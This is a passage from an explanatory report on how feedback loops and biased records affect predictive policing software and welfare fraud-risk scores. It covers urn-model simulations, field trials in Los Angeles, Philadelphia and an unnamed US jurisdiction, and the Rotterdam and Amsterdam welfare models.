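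But the result holds only in the very long run. In this urn, the number of red balls grows roughly as the number of black balls to the power 10/11. For an even split to become one of 10% and 90%, the records from area B would have to multiply by 9¹¹, or about 31 billion. If the discovery rates were 10% and 20%, those records would have to multiply by only 81. In a department with two nearly equal areas, the starting data would therefore largely decide the split that the department sees, and it would never see the final state.

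Drift is faster in a system that discards old records, as PredPol does, because the total stays small and new records keep their influence. Ensign and colleagues simulated this with estimates from the Oakland study. One area started with 609 records and had 3.69 drug incidents a day, while the other started with 379 records and had 2.82 incidents a day. Each record had a 1% chance of being deleted every day. Over 1,000 simulated days, the urn converged on sending every patrol to the busier area, which should have received 56.7% of them. Ensign and colleagues also ran PredPol itself through a simulated year 300 times. Its allocation varied widely between runs and did not converge on the right share.

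In 2022, Adriane Chapman and colleagues ran an experiment that resembles the case of equal crime rates. They spread invented crimes uniformly at random and ran PredPol on them, sending police to the ten top-ranked regions. Hot spots appeared within 48 simulated days, but not when the researchers removed the feedback. Chapman's team attributed the hot spots to the model. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* argues that the shortage of police could equally be the cause, since only ten regions could receive any, however similar the regions were.

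### Adding residents' reports

So far, the urn has gained balls only from discovered incidents, but reports of incidents come in whether or not an officer is present. To include them, Ensign and colleagues weighted discovered incidents by w_d and reported incidents by w_r, where w_d + w_r = 1.

Let the rate of crime be 10% in A and 20% in B, for both discovery and reporting, and let both weights be 0.5. Area A has a third of the crime. If it gets a share x of the patrols, the average weight of new records each day is

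- from A: 0.5 × 0.10 (reported) + 0.5 × 0.10 × x (discovered) = 0.05 + 0.05x
- from B: 0.5 × 0.20 (reported) + 0.5 × 0.20 × (1 − x) (discovered) = 0.20 − 0.10x

The two together make 0.25 − 0.05x. The urn can settle only where A's share of new records equals its share of existing ones:

x = (0.05 + 0.05x) / (0.25 − 0.05x)

Multiplying out gives 0.05x² − 0.20x + 0.05 = 0, and dividing by 0.05 gives x² − 4x + 1 = 0. The solutions are 2 − √3, which is about 0.268, and 2 + √3, which cannot be a share because it is greater than 1. Area A ends up with 26.8% of the patrols instead of 33.3%. The share converges to this value from any start with at least one ball of each colour, by a theorem in Renlund's *Generalized Pólya urns via stochastic approximation* (2010).

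The same calculation with other weights shows how much depends on the share of discovered incidents in the data:

| Weight of discovered incidents | Area A's long-run share of patrols (correct share: 33.3%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% |
| 0.25 | 31.0% |
| 0.5 | 26.8% |
| 0.75 | 18.4% |
| 0.9 | 8.9% |
| 1 | 0% |

Reports from residents therefore turn a runaway loop into one that settles at a wrong value, and the error is small if discovered incidents carry little weight. Reports also solve the problem of identical areas, because giving reports any weight at all eventually brings the share to 50%. A department has little use for a forecast unless crime rates differ, but Ensign and colleagues stress that the remaining error is largest when they do differ and discovered incidents count heavily.

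### Discarding records to correct the loop

Ensign and colleagues propose correcting the records by discarding some of the incidents that officers discover. If 90% of patrols go to area A and the rest go to area B, the department discards 90% of the incidents discovered in A and 10% of those discovered in B. Suppose crime is equally common in both areas and an officer finds it on one visit in ten. In 1,000 visits, 900 of them to A, the officer discovers 90 incidents in A and 10 in B. After discarding, about nine remain from each area, and the records correctly show equal crime.

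This works for any split of patrols. The probability that a patrol visits A, finds crime there and has its record kept is x × λ_A × (1 − x). For B it is (1 − x) × λ_B × x. Both contain x(1 − x), so the ratio of surviving records is λ_A to λ_B. With discovery rates of 10% in A and 11% in B, A's share of the urn now converges on 47.6%. Reported incidents need no such filter because, in this model, they do not depend on patrols.

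A department could apply the filter to its data without altering the forecasting software. When Ensign and colleagues did this with PredPol, its allocation still fluctuated, but around the correct share.

Survey statisticians use a version of this idea that keeps all the data, whereas the filter discards 82 of the 100 records. Horvitz–Thompson weighting, which dates from 1952, weights each observation in inverse proportion to its chance of entering the sample. The 90 discoveries in A would each count 1/0.9 times and the 10 in B 1/0.1 times, so both areas would score 100. But each record from B carries nine times the weight of one from A, so a few lucky finds there can change the estimate a lot. Neither method can help with an area that police never visit, so every area needs some chance of a patrol.

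Both methods also assume that the rate at which officers discover crime is proportional to the true rate. If officers search people in A twice as thoroughly as people in B, they will find twice as much crime per visit even if the true rates are equal, and the corrected system will send two-thirds of the patrols to A. Ensign and colleagues make the same assumption about residents' reports. They acknowledge considerable evidence against it and warn that their solutions might not work if it is false.

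### When residents report unequally

Akpinar and colleagues tested a system that uses only reports from victims, the kind of data that PredPol and HunchLab said they relied on. They used a survey by the chamber of commerce of Bogotá, Colombia, which asked roughly 10,000 residents whether they had been victims of crime in the first half of 2014 and whether they had told the police. The share of victims who had told the police ranged from 13% to 33% across the city's 19 urban districts.

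Such differences can reverse how two districts rank in police data. In Usaquén, 18% of residents had been victims of crime and 13% of those had reported it, so about 2.3% of residents appeared in the data. In Kennedy, 13% had been victims and 28% of those had reported it, so about 3.6% appeared. Police data would show Kennedy as the more dangerous district, although its residents were victims less often.

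The researchers generated six years of artificial crime to match the survey, deleted the unreported incidents and trained a model much like PredPol on about four years of the remaining data. The model then chose 50 one-square-kilometre hot spots for each of 189 days. The researchers repeated the whole process 50 times. On average, the model placed 20.4% of the correct number of hot spots in Usaquén and 126.1% in Kennedy. In the district of Rafael Uribe Uribe, where 15% of victims reported the crime, a square had to have 2.7 times as much true crime as one in Kennedy for the model to select it. A simple moving average of past crime gave similar results, so the errors came mainly from the data.

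The bias did not simply fall on the poor. Usaquén is one of the wealthiest districts in Bogotá, and the districts with too many hot spots included middle-class and working-class ones. The authors expect different patterns in other cities. Having too few hot spots also harms a district if patrols protect people.

Akpinar and colleagues tried to correct for unreported crime by dividing each district's predicted crime by its reporting rate. Most districts then received roughly the right number of hot spots, but often in the wrong squares. The correction raises the prediction for every square in a district by the same factor, so it cannot show where in the district the unreported crimes happened. A full correction would need a separate survey in each of hundreds of small areas, and the surveys would have to ask where crimes happened, because existing ones usually record only where victims live.

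Smaller errors may matter less. P. Jeffrey Brantingham, one of the developers of PredPol, removed between 2% and 20% of the crimes from a real dataset to imitate officers who downgrade offences because of personal bias. *A Comparative Simulation Study*, which summarises his work, reports that the model's parameters changed noticeably only when he removed a substantial proportion. Adding false crimes had a noticeable effect from 10% upwards. However, the gap between reporting rates of 13% and 33% is far larger than any distortion he tested, and the ranking of places could change even if the parameters stayed stable.

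Later work has not solved the problem of missing reports. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) distinguishes a victim's decision to report a crime from an officer's decision to record it, but treats them as one because police forces almost never release the data needed to separate them. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) compares the records of similar places to find unusual ones, but cautions that an unusual record is not an estimate of how much crime is missing from it.

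In the Bogotá simulation, patrols had no effect on the data, so there was no feedback loop. A simulation in *FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025), a tool for simulating how a system's fairness changes over time, added one. The researchers assumed that police learn of 80% to 100% of incidents in hot spots and 20% to 50% elsewhere, and ran 105 combinations of settings. Their measure of unequal police allocation between districts rose from an average of 0.7% at the start to 21.5% at the end.

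The discovery rate outside hot spots explained 69% of the variation in how much inequality grew, while the rate inside them explained only about 5%. The strength of the loop therefore depended mostly on how much the police still learned about places they were not watching. But the assumed gap in discovery rates between hot spots and other places is very wide, and the real gap is probably much narrower for crimes that victims report themselves.

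### PredPol against ordinary hot-spot maps

None of these simulations compared PredPol with what a police department would do without it. The usual alternative is a hot-spot map, which also relies on past records. In the Baltimore study, Samin Semsar and colleagues compared PredPol with two such maps, one based on the past month of crime and the other on about a year. The maps used kernel density estimation, which places a small smooth hump on each past crime and adds the humps together. Unlike PredPol, this method weights old and recent crimes equally.

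The simulation covered 300 days from January 2019. The researchers varied three things: the number of officers (40 or 400), the share of crime that residents reported (none or 40%), and the type of crime (all recorded crime or only aggravated assault). They ran each of the eight combinations 20 times. One officer in a neighbourhood had a 50% chance of detecting each crime there, two officers had a 75% chance, and three had an 87.5% chance. Every night, the simulation added the newly detected and reported crimes to the data used to allocate officers the next day.

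Averaged over the 300 days, PredPol detected the largest proportion of crime in seven of the eight settings. It was also the fairest system on most measures. In six settings it had the smallest gap between Black and White neighbourhoods in police presence relative to crime, and in six it spread officers most evenly across individual neighbourhoods. The detection formula may account for part of the link between evenness and accuracy, because the first officer in a neighbourhood raises detection by 50 percentage points and the second adds only 25.

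PredPol's advantage shrank over time. By the last day, the map with the longer history was the most accurate system in six settings. The trends in fairness also went against PredPol, as the number of settings in which each gap widened shows:

| Gap that widened over 300 days | PredPol | One-month map | Longer-history map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality of policing between individual neighbourhoods | 8 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
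| Black–White gap in police presence relative to crime | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Black–White gap in average share of police | 4 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 2 of 8 |

Bias also grew fastest under PredPol on most measures, though on the last measure it usually grew faster under the one-month map. Semsar and colleagues think the ranking might reverse in a longer run, but they stopped at 300 days because beyond that, changes in crime itself would have been hard to separate from feedback. With only eight settings, all from one city, small differences between the counts mean little.

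The feedback amplified whatever pattern the crime records contained, so the direction of the racial bias depended on the data. When PredPol used data on aggravated assault, its patrols drifted towards Black neighbourhoods. When it used all recorded crime, they drifted towards White ones in most settings, and most of the neighbourhoods it over-policed most often, such as Mount Vernon and Canton, were White. Lum and Isaac's result for drug crime in Oakland therefore does not hold for every city and offence. Across all the simulations, Black neighbourhoods still usually received more police on average.

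The study treated Baltimore's police records as a complete list of crimes, so it accepted any bias in them as fact. It also used the same reporting rate for every neighbourhood, which the Bogotá survey suggests is unrealistic.

### Deterrence and other missing reactions

In all of these models, patrols change what police know about crime but not how much crime there is. But patrols are meant to prevent crime, and if they succeed, they can reverse the loop.

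Suppose an area would have 100 offences a year without patrols, and residents would report 40 of them. A patrol finds half of the offences that residents don't report, so 70% are recorded instead of 40%. If the patrol prevents no offences, the record grows from 40 to 70. To keep the record at 40, the patrol would have to prevent 43% of offences, since 70% of the remaining 57 is about 40. If it prevents fewer, the record still grows, which leads the algorithm to send more patrols.

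Burglary could be different. If residents report 50 of 100 burglaries and patrols discover only another five, patrols that prevent more than about 9% of burglaries will lower the number recorded. The feedback loop is then a damping one, but Akpinar and colleagues point out that the software may move officers away from a neighbourhood because they are deterring crime there.

Mathematical models of burglary do include such reactions. *Crime hotspot dynamics in residential burglary models with police response* (2026) describes earlier work in which patrols either suppress hot spots or shift them elsewhere, depending on how police deploy. It adds that real departments respond with a delay because they need time to process information and move officers.

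Policing can also affect whether residents report crime. Akpinar and colleagues cite research finding that Milwaukee residents, particularly in Black neighbourhoods, became far less likely to report crime after news broke of police violence against an unarmed Black man. Reported incidents, which Ensign and colleagues treated as independent of policing, may therefore fall where residents have come to distrust the police. Semsar and colleagues note that officers, too, are typically more vigilant when they enter a predicted hot spot, which would raise the discovery rate there and strengthen an amplifying loop.

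For burglary and other crimes that victims usually report, even the direction of the feedback loop depends on how much patrols deter crime, so a simulation that leaves out deterrence can't determine whether patrolling an area leads to more or fewer patrols there later.

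## What field studies of predictive policing found

Several police departments have tested crime-forecasting software in the field, mostly to find out whether it reduces crime. None of these tests covered the full feedback loop, in which patrols affect crime records, records affect forecasts, and forecasts affect later patrols. They do provide evidence on the first step, whether sending officers to a place raises or lowers the crime recorded there.

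### Los Angeles and Kent

Mohler and colleagues ran the best-known trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. For each shift, the aftershock model and a human crime analyst each marked 20 boxes on a map, and officers received one of the two maps, chosen at random each day. The maps looked alike, and officers did not know there were two kinds. Commanders asked officers to visit the boxes when they had time to spare and let them choose their tactics. The trial days in the three divisions added up to 510.

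In Kent, the researchers tested only accuracy. Patrol officers never received the maps, so the trial could not measure crime reduction or feedback. Over 58 days, the software's boxes contained 9.8% of the targeted crimes in Maidstone, compared with 6.8% for the analyst's boxes. In Sevenoaks, the figures were 6.8% and 4.0%. Each set of boxes covered about 0.1% of the land. In Los Angeles, where officers used the maps, those drawn by the software captured 4.2% of crimes and those drawn by an analyst captured 2.2%.

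Five of the trial's seven authors had a stake in the product. George Mohler and P. Jeffrey Brantingham co-founded PredPol, and three others sat on its advisory board. The remaining two worked for the police forces involved.

The trial is usually cited for a 7.4% fall in crime. Mohler's team derived this figure by plotting each day's crime against the minutes officers had spent in the boxes, not by comparing the two kinds of day. On days with the software's map, every 1,000 minutes was associated with about one fewer crime. At average patrol levels, that is 4.3 fewer crimes a week in a division that would otherwise have had 58. On days with the analyst's map, the slope was about half as steep and not statistically significant.

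The random draw determined which map officers used, but not how long they patrolled. Officers went to the boxes between calls for service, so they had less time for this on days with more crime. Crime would therefore be lower on days with more patrolling even if patrols deterred nobody.

The trial's crime counts also allow a direct comparison of the two kinds of day:

| Division | Crimes per day, software's map | Crimes per day, analyst's map |
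|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| North Hollywood | 8.7 | 8.9 |
| Southwest | 8.4 | 8.4 |

The difference is tiny, but a trial of this size could easily miss a real advantage of 4%, roughly what the two slopes imply. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) acknowledge in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* that the estimates are too imprecise to show that the software's maps prevented more crime than the analysts' did.

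In the trial's Southwest division, the software's boxes contained 4.7% of targeted crimes on days when officers did not have its map, and 3.9% on days when they did. If patrols had been adding many crime records, the share should have risen on days with the map. The fall was only eight crimes, so it could be chance, but the comparison shows no sign of an amplifying feedback loop for burglary and car theft.

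The software kept sending officers to the same places. Thirty days after its first map of Southwest, 62% of its boxes were still in place, compared with 3% of the analyst's. A feedback loop could cause this, but so could a model that ranks places using a full year of records in a city where some blocks actually have more burglaries.

### Philadelphia

Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment*, tested what officers should do with a forecast. They used HunchLab and declared no financial interest in it. They randomly assigned 20 police districts to four conditions, five districts to each:

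- no access to the forecasts
- officers heard about the forecast areas at roll-call
- a marked police car also patrolled only those areas
- an unmarked car did the same, often with officers in plain clothes

The software picked three blocks per district for each eight-hour shift. The first phase covered property crime in the summer of 2015, and the second covered violent crime the following winter.

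Districts with marked cars had 31% fewer property crimes than expected in and immediately around the chosen blocks. The difference was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from a 73% fall to a 78% rise. Unmarked cars and roll-call briefings made little difference. In the violent-crime phase, recorded crime was higher than in the control districts under all three treatments, by 56% where officers were only briefed and by 24% where they had a marked car. None of these differences was statistically significant.

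The estimates are so imprecise because very little crime happens in a few city blocks over eight hours. In the forecast areas, the five control districts together had only 68 property crimes during the property phase and 24 violent crimes during the violent phase. A rise in recorded violence is consistent with officers discovering more of it, but these numbers are too small to support any conclusion.

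HunchLab also added a little randomness to its choice of blocks, because officers in another city had complained that returning to the same ones was boring. The randomness made the forecasts slightly less accurate, but it would probably have slowed any feedback loop, since patrols did not always go to the highest-scoring blocks.

Independent evaluations elsewhere have also failed to show that predictive policing reduces crime. According to R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing, Part 6*, a randomised evaluation in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no meaningful drop in property crime, and the inspector general of the Los Angeles police found too little data to show that PredPol worked. The department stopped using it in 2020. A 2024 review that R Street Institute cites screened 161 studies of place-based forecasting and found only six randomised field tests that accounted for displacement.

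### Arrests by race in Los Angeles

Brantingham and colleagues re-examined the Los Angeles trial to see whether the software had changed who was arrested. They counted arrests for all offences, not only the burglaries and thefts that the software forecast. Two of the three authors were co-founders and directors of PredPol.

Across whole divisions, the racial mix of arrests was much the same on days with the analyst's map as on days with the software's. In Southwest, for instance, Black people made up 66% of arrests on the analyst's days and 67% on the software's, counting only arrests of Black, Latino and white people. A test covering all three divisions found no significant difference.

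Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled when the software chose the boxes, from 102 to 208 in Southwest. Brantingham's team attributed the increase to the software's greater accuracy, because its boxes also had more crime. Arrests per recorded crime were about the same in two divisions and lower in the third. Adjusting for recorded crime is reasonable, but it would hide some of the effect if officers recorded some of those crimes only because they were patrolling the boxes.

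The racial mix of arrests inside the boxes did not change significantly either, but there were few arrests to compare. In Southwest, the Black share rose from 70% to 76%, and the true change could have been anything from a fall of about four percentage points to a rise of about 17. The study therefore rules out a very large immediate shift in who was arrested, but not a moderate one.

The comparison could not have detected a slow feedback loop, however many arrests it covered. Suppose using the software had gradually raised the Black share of arrests in a division from 60% to 70% over a year, because each round of patrols added records that led to more patrols in the same places. The analyst and the software used the same police records, and the random draw mixed their days together. By the end of the year, the share would have been close to 70% on both kinds of day, so the comparison would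 have shown no difference.

This trial also gave a feedback loop little chance to develop. The software used reports of burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles, which come mostly from victims, so drug arrests did not affect the next day's map. The trial lasted between 167 and 239 days in each division, while the software used 365 days of records. Even on the last day, at least a third of its data came from before the trial. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* points out that Brantingham's team did not look at long-term use or feedback.

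The authors were optimistic that their result would extend to other cities that used the same data and methods, but thought "pessimism may be warranted" if a department forecast arrests or offences that depend on officers' discretion.

For The Markup's *The Disparate Impact of Predictive Policing Software* (2021), journalists analysed more than 5.9 million PredPol predictions delivered to dozens of American agencies. They found persistent differences in race and income between the neighbourhoods the software targeted and those it did not. This is strong evidence about where the software directed patrols, but it cannot show whether a feedback loop produced the pattern, because bias already in the records or real differences in crime could also produce it.

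### A change in PredPol's inputs

The most informative study of the feedback loop's first link is *Algorithmic Policing*, a working paper by the economist Ranae Jabri (2023). Jabri studied an unnamed American jurisdiction of more than a million people where police used PredPol. For each day shift, the software marked the 24 boxes with the highest predicted risk in each district, and officers were supposed to patrol them between calls.

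The software picks these boxes because they have more crime, so comparing them with the rest of the city would be useless. Jabri needed similar boxes that officers had not been told about, and a small administrative change supplied them. Until 20 November 2019, the department's boxes were based on records of car break-ins, vehicle thefts, robberies, aggravated assaults and calls reporting gunshots. The department then added records of residential and commercial burglary, which moved some of the boxes. The official in charge told Jabri that the change came about at random, and patrol officers had no particular reason to notice it.

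PredPol nevertheless went on calculating the old boxes in the background without sending them to anyone. Jabri could therefore see where officers would have been told to go if nothing had changed, and compare old-list boxes that officers received with old-list boxes that they did not. In simplified form, the equation for the number of crimes in a box on one shift is

crimes = β × (old list, delivered) + δ × (old list, delivered or not) + ξ × (new list, delivered) + controls

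Each bracket is 1 if the description fits the box on that shift and 0 otherwise. The number δ measures whatever is different about the places on the old list, whether or not police know about them. The number β is the effect of telling officers to go there.

The boxes dropped from officers' lists were probably those nearest the cut-off, because boxes with very high scores would have stayed on. The controls address this by accounting for each box's usual level of crime, its recent crimes and anything affecting the whole district that day. If the controls were not enough, Jabri most likely underestimated the effect of patrols.

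Serious crime fell by about 3 incidents per 1,000 boxes, or nearly a third, from an average of 9.3. With 24 boxes per district per day, that amounts to only about one serious crime prevented in each district every two weeks. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction is wide, running from almost zero to nearly 6 per 1,000. Jabri found no sign that crime had moved into the eight surrounding boxes.

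A second method, which compared boxes just above and below the software's cut-off, gave a larger fall of 5 per 1,000. For this method, Jabri had to estimate the risk scores with a neural network and discard the boxes it misclassified, so the first estimate is probably more reliable.

A crime forecast for one city block on one shift will nearly always miss, even if it is much better than chance. R Street Institute reports that about 23,600 predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, almost never matched a reported crime. Given the average of 9.3, more than 99% of box visits in Jabri's data would also have coincided with no serious crime, although the boxes had over five times the average rate of the places studied.

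### Who was arrested in the boxes

Jabri then estimated how arrests changed for each racial group, relative to the number expected if officers had not received the box. For white people, the expected number was 0.41 arrests for serious violence per 1,000 boxes, and patrols reduced it by 0.34, or 82%. For Black people, the expected number was 0.99, and patrols reduced it by 0.08, or 8%.

| Arrests | White: expected per 1,000 | White: change | Black: expected per 1,000 | Black: change | p-value of the gap |
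|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious violence, in the box | 0.41 | −82% | 0.99 | −8% | 0.085 |
| Serious violence, box and its neighbours | 0.94 | −68% | 1.95 | +24% | 0.019 |
| Serious property crime, in the box | 0.55 | −100% | 1.27 | −70% | 0.64 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if patrols affected both groups in the same proportion. The gap for violence is fairly convincing once the neighbouring boxes are included, and property crime shows no detectable gap. None of the percentages is precise. For example, a fall of exactly 100% only means that the estimated reduction happened to equal the expected number.

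For violence, the gap widened mainly because police arrested fewer white people. The estimated rise in arrests of Black people around the boxes could easily be due to chance. Jabri considers the results consistent with officers enforcing the law unequally inside the boxes. But patrols may also have deterred some groups of offenders more than others, and arrest counts cannot separate the two explanations.

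Traffic arrests fit the first explanation better, since officers have a lot of discretion over whom to stop. Traffic arrests of Black people rose, though the rise was only marginally significant. The gap between Black and white people was statistically significant (p = 0.047).

These results are compatible with those from Los Angeles because the two studies made different comparisons. Brantingham's team compared two maps that both sent officers to boxes, so any bias common to all box patrols would have cancelled out. Jabri compared places that officers knew were boxes with similar places that they did not know were boxes, and separated arrests by offence. The first comparison is more useful to a department choosing between software and an analyst, and the second to a resident of a targeted block.

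### Deterrence against discovery

Whether the loop damps or amplifies depends on whether deterrence removes more crimes from a place's records than discovery adds. Jabri's estimates have different signs for different kinds of record:

| Record | Change per 1,000 boxes | Average in boxes | Effect on later scores if the software uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious property and violent crime | −2.9 | 9.3 | Lowers them |
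| Calls reporting gunshots | +0.6 | 0.5 | Raises them |
| Traffic incidents | +0.8 (marginal) | 1.7 | Raises them |

Victims report most of the serious crimes, while officers discover most traffic offences. Reports of gunshots may depend partly on police presence, because officers may hear the shots and call them in, and residents may be more willing to call when police are close.

This department used gunshot calls in its forecasts but not traffic incidents. If the software gave every record equal weight, a patrol would lead to a net reduction of about 2.3 records per 1,000 boxes, and the feedback loop would be damping overall. A department that forecast only gunshots would have an amplifying loop, even with the same software and officers.

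Lum and Isaac's Oakland simulation assumed that patrols would increase recorded drug crime by 20%, whereas Jabri found that serious crime fell by almost a third. Both could be right, because officers generate most drug records, as they do traffic records. But nobody has measured the effect of box patrols on drug records in the same way, so the 20% is still an assumption.

For most places, the loop was also probably weak. Of the 1,924 boxes that appeared on the old list during the roughly nine-month study, nearly half were on it for fewer than six day shifts. A box listed 100 times would lose about 0.3 serious crimes from its record, which hardly changes a forecast based on a year of data. Only about 120 boxes were listed more often than that. If a runaway loop exists, it should be in those few places that the software selects almost every day.

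These findings concern only how patrols affect records. Jabri did not examine whether the changed records affected later forecasts, and the study covers one jurisdiction. Jabri has collected similar data from other American cities and plans to repeat the analysis there.

### Predictive policing in Britain

The R Street Institute reports that predictive policing has largely receded as a standalone product in the United States. The company SoundThinking took over Geolitica's clients and now sells forecasting as part of a wider set of tools. Some governments have banned certain uses.

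Amnesty International UK's *Automated Racism* (February 2025) found that three-quarters of British police forces were using technology to try to predict crime. That count includes systems that forecast who will offend as well as where crime will happen, whereas the trials in Los Angeles and Philadelphia tested only forecasts of places. The British government published a white paper on police reform in January 2026 and plans a national crime map.

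Supporters argue that forecasts help understaffed police forces reach the most dangerous places before somebody gets hurt. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* gives the example of using forecasts to direct a knife-crime prevention unit. Brantingham and colleagues ask whether police would be negligent to ignore accurate forecasts for fear of bias.

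Amnesty International UK argues that the forecasts cannot be fair because the data are biased, particularly against Black and other racialised people in deprived areas. Its researchers used freedom of information requests, public documents and interviews with residents and experts. They concluded that predictive policing systems lead to racial profiling and breach Britain's human rights obligations, and called for a ban.

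The field studies do not settle this dispute. They provide some evidence that visible patrols in high-crime blocks can prevent some property crime, but they do not show that patrols reduce crime more when software chooses the blocks than when an analyst does. They also give Amnesty some support, since Jabri found wider racial gaps in certain arrests even where serious crime fell. But that study was American, and no trial has measured whether forecasts in Britain change who gets stopped or arrested.

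A British crime map based on knife possession would be far more exposed to an amplifying feedback loop than one based on stabbings. Police record possession mostly when they search somebody, but they usually learn of stabbings from victims, witnesses or hospitals.

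## Automated checks and wrongful exclusion in welfare systems

An agency that trains a fraud-risk score on its past investigations has no results for people it didn't investigate, just as police who map knife possession from their own searches have none for people they didn't search. Automated checks can also harm claimants without predicting anything, if they are used to find that claimants owe money or have failed to comply, and claimants then have to prove otherwise. The best-documented fraud scores are from Rotterdam and Amsterdam, while Australia and Indiana are examples of shifting the burden of proof to claimants.

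### What a fraud score learns

Suppose a city has two groups of 1,000 claimants each, A and B, and 10% of each group are breaking the rules. Investigators check 400 people at random in A and 100 in B, so they find 40 violations in A and 10 in B. If the city's analysts count unchecked claimants as honest, the recorded violation rate is 4% in A and 1% in B. A model trained on these records will rate members of A as four times as risky as members of B.

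The analysts can avoid this mistake by training only on people who were investigated. Both groups then show the correct rate of 10%, but only because investigators picked people at random within each group. If investigators instead check 100 random people in A and follow up 100 tips from neighbours in B, half of them correct, they find 10 violations in A and 50 in B. B then looks five times as risky, although both groups have the same true rate.

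This can lead to runaway feedback, as in the patrol loop, if analysts count the people nobody checked as honest, because every extra check in the group with the higher score then makes that group look worse. If analysts leave unchecked people out, new checks can correct the error. Suppose investigators check 200 more people in B because of the score, with no tips to guide them. Tips have already led them to 50 of B's 100 rule-breakers, so the new checks will find only about 11 more, and B's apparent rate will fall from 50% to about 20%. The correction fails if investigators search harder when they know somebody has a high score.

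### Rotterdam's risk score

Rotterdam pays welfare benefits to about 30,000 people. From 2017 to 2021, the city ranked these recipients with a model that the consulting firm Accenture helped build. Each year it investigated, on average, about 1,000 of the highest-ranked recipients. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, persuaded the city to release the model. The city also accidentally released part of the training data.

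The model used 315 inputs, including age, gender, command of Dutch and the length of a person's last relationship. Of these, 54 were caseworkers' subjective judgements. One field held caseworkers' general comments, but the model used only whether it was blank. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), a comment that someone "shows no desire to achieve results" therefore had the same effect as a comment that the person did show such a desire.

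Lighthouse tested many of the inputs by copying the records, changing one trait for everyone and counting how many people then scored above the high-risk threshold. It also made simple comparisons between groups, which do not isolate the effect of a single trait.

| Who was likelier to be flagged | Compared with | How many times as likely | Other traits held equal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who struggle with Dutch | People fluent in Dutch | 2.2 | Yes |
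| Women | Men | 1.25 | Yes |
| People with money problems | People without | More than 2 | No |
| Parents | Non-parents | Slightly more than 2 | No |

Parenthood had little effect by itself. Most of the gap came from traits that often go with it, such as having been in a relationship.

The model's training data covered 12,707 people whom Rotterdam had investigated, and about half of them had broken a rule. When the city picked people at random, it found violations in about 21% of cases. The rate was higher in the training data because officials had chosen many of those people after anonymous tips or in checks on particular categories, such as all men in one postcode. Only 52 people in the data were under 27, compared with about 880 in a representative sample, yet being young raised a person's score more than any other trait. The model also did not distinguish honest mistakes from deliberate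 fraud.

Rotterdam's own evaluation found the model 50% more accurate than random selection. If this means 50% more violations found per investigation, 100 investigations would uncover about 32 violations instead of 21, and 68 people would still be investigated unnecessarily.

Lighthouse could not establish whether the groups with high scores broke the rules more often, because the city withheld the results of the investigations. The tests therefore show which groups faced more scrutiny, but not how much of it was mistaken or whether the skew grew over time. Rotterdam retrained the model every year on data that included cases the model had selected, which could create a feedback loop, but it also kept adding results from random checks, which would weaken one.

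In 2021 the city's audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, warned in *Gekleurde technologie* that the model might produce biased results by using low literacy as a proxy. It also found that the city did not evaluate whether its algorithms worked better than older methods. Rotterdam suspended the model that year. The city later accepted Lighthouse's main findings and said it had changed the inputs four times before giving up.

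Other agencies have kept too little data for anyone to check. According to GIJN's *How We Did It*, Denmark's welfare agency told Amnesty International that it overwrites its records of high-risk cases and holds no demographic data on them. The agency also refused to release its code, partly because fraudsters might exploit it.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to avoid such failures with Smart Check, a model it began designing in 2019 to screen new welfare applications. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the project, drawing on interviews with the people involved. Before Smart Check, caseworkers picked out suspicious applications for investigators, who can demand bank records and in some cases visit homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing. The city hoped the model would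 send fewer people to investigators and be right more often, and projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

As safeguards, Amsterdam chose a type of model whose workings staff could inspect and gave it only 15 inputs, such as assets and past benefits. The city left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry for the model in the Dutch government's public register of algorithms, one employee would review each flag, a second would investigate and a third would decide. The consulting firm Deloitte and the city's personal data commission both approved the project.

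A council that represents benefit recipients persuaded the city to drop some inputs, including age, but in March 2022 it called for an end to the experiment. It argued that scoring everybody was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations and then had to decide what "fair" meant. Lighthouse Reports, which also audited Smart Check, published these figures for the original model:

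| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The second row shows a bias against non-Dutch applicants, who were more likely to face a needless investigation. The third shows a bias against Dutch applicants, because flags on them were more likely to be wrong. If the groups differ in how often their applications need investigation, reducing one gap generally widens another. Amsterdam chose to equalise the second row, so that needless investigations would fall evenly across the groups.

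The city then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and staff re-examined those it flagged, without any consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do, and found that they instead wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

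To correct the model, the city reweighted its training data. Suppose the data contained 100 Western and 100 non-Western applicants, and investigators had labelled 40 of the first group and 60 of the second as worth investigating. Analysts could count each labelled Western applicant as 1.25 people and each labelled non-Western applicant as 0.83, and swap the weights for those without the label. Each group would then count as 50 labelled and 50 unlabelled people, so nationality alone would no longer predict the label.

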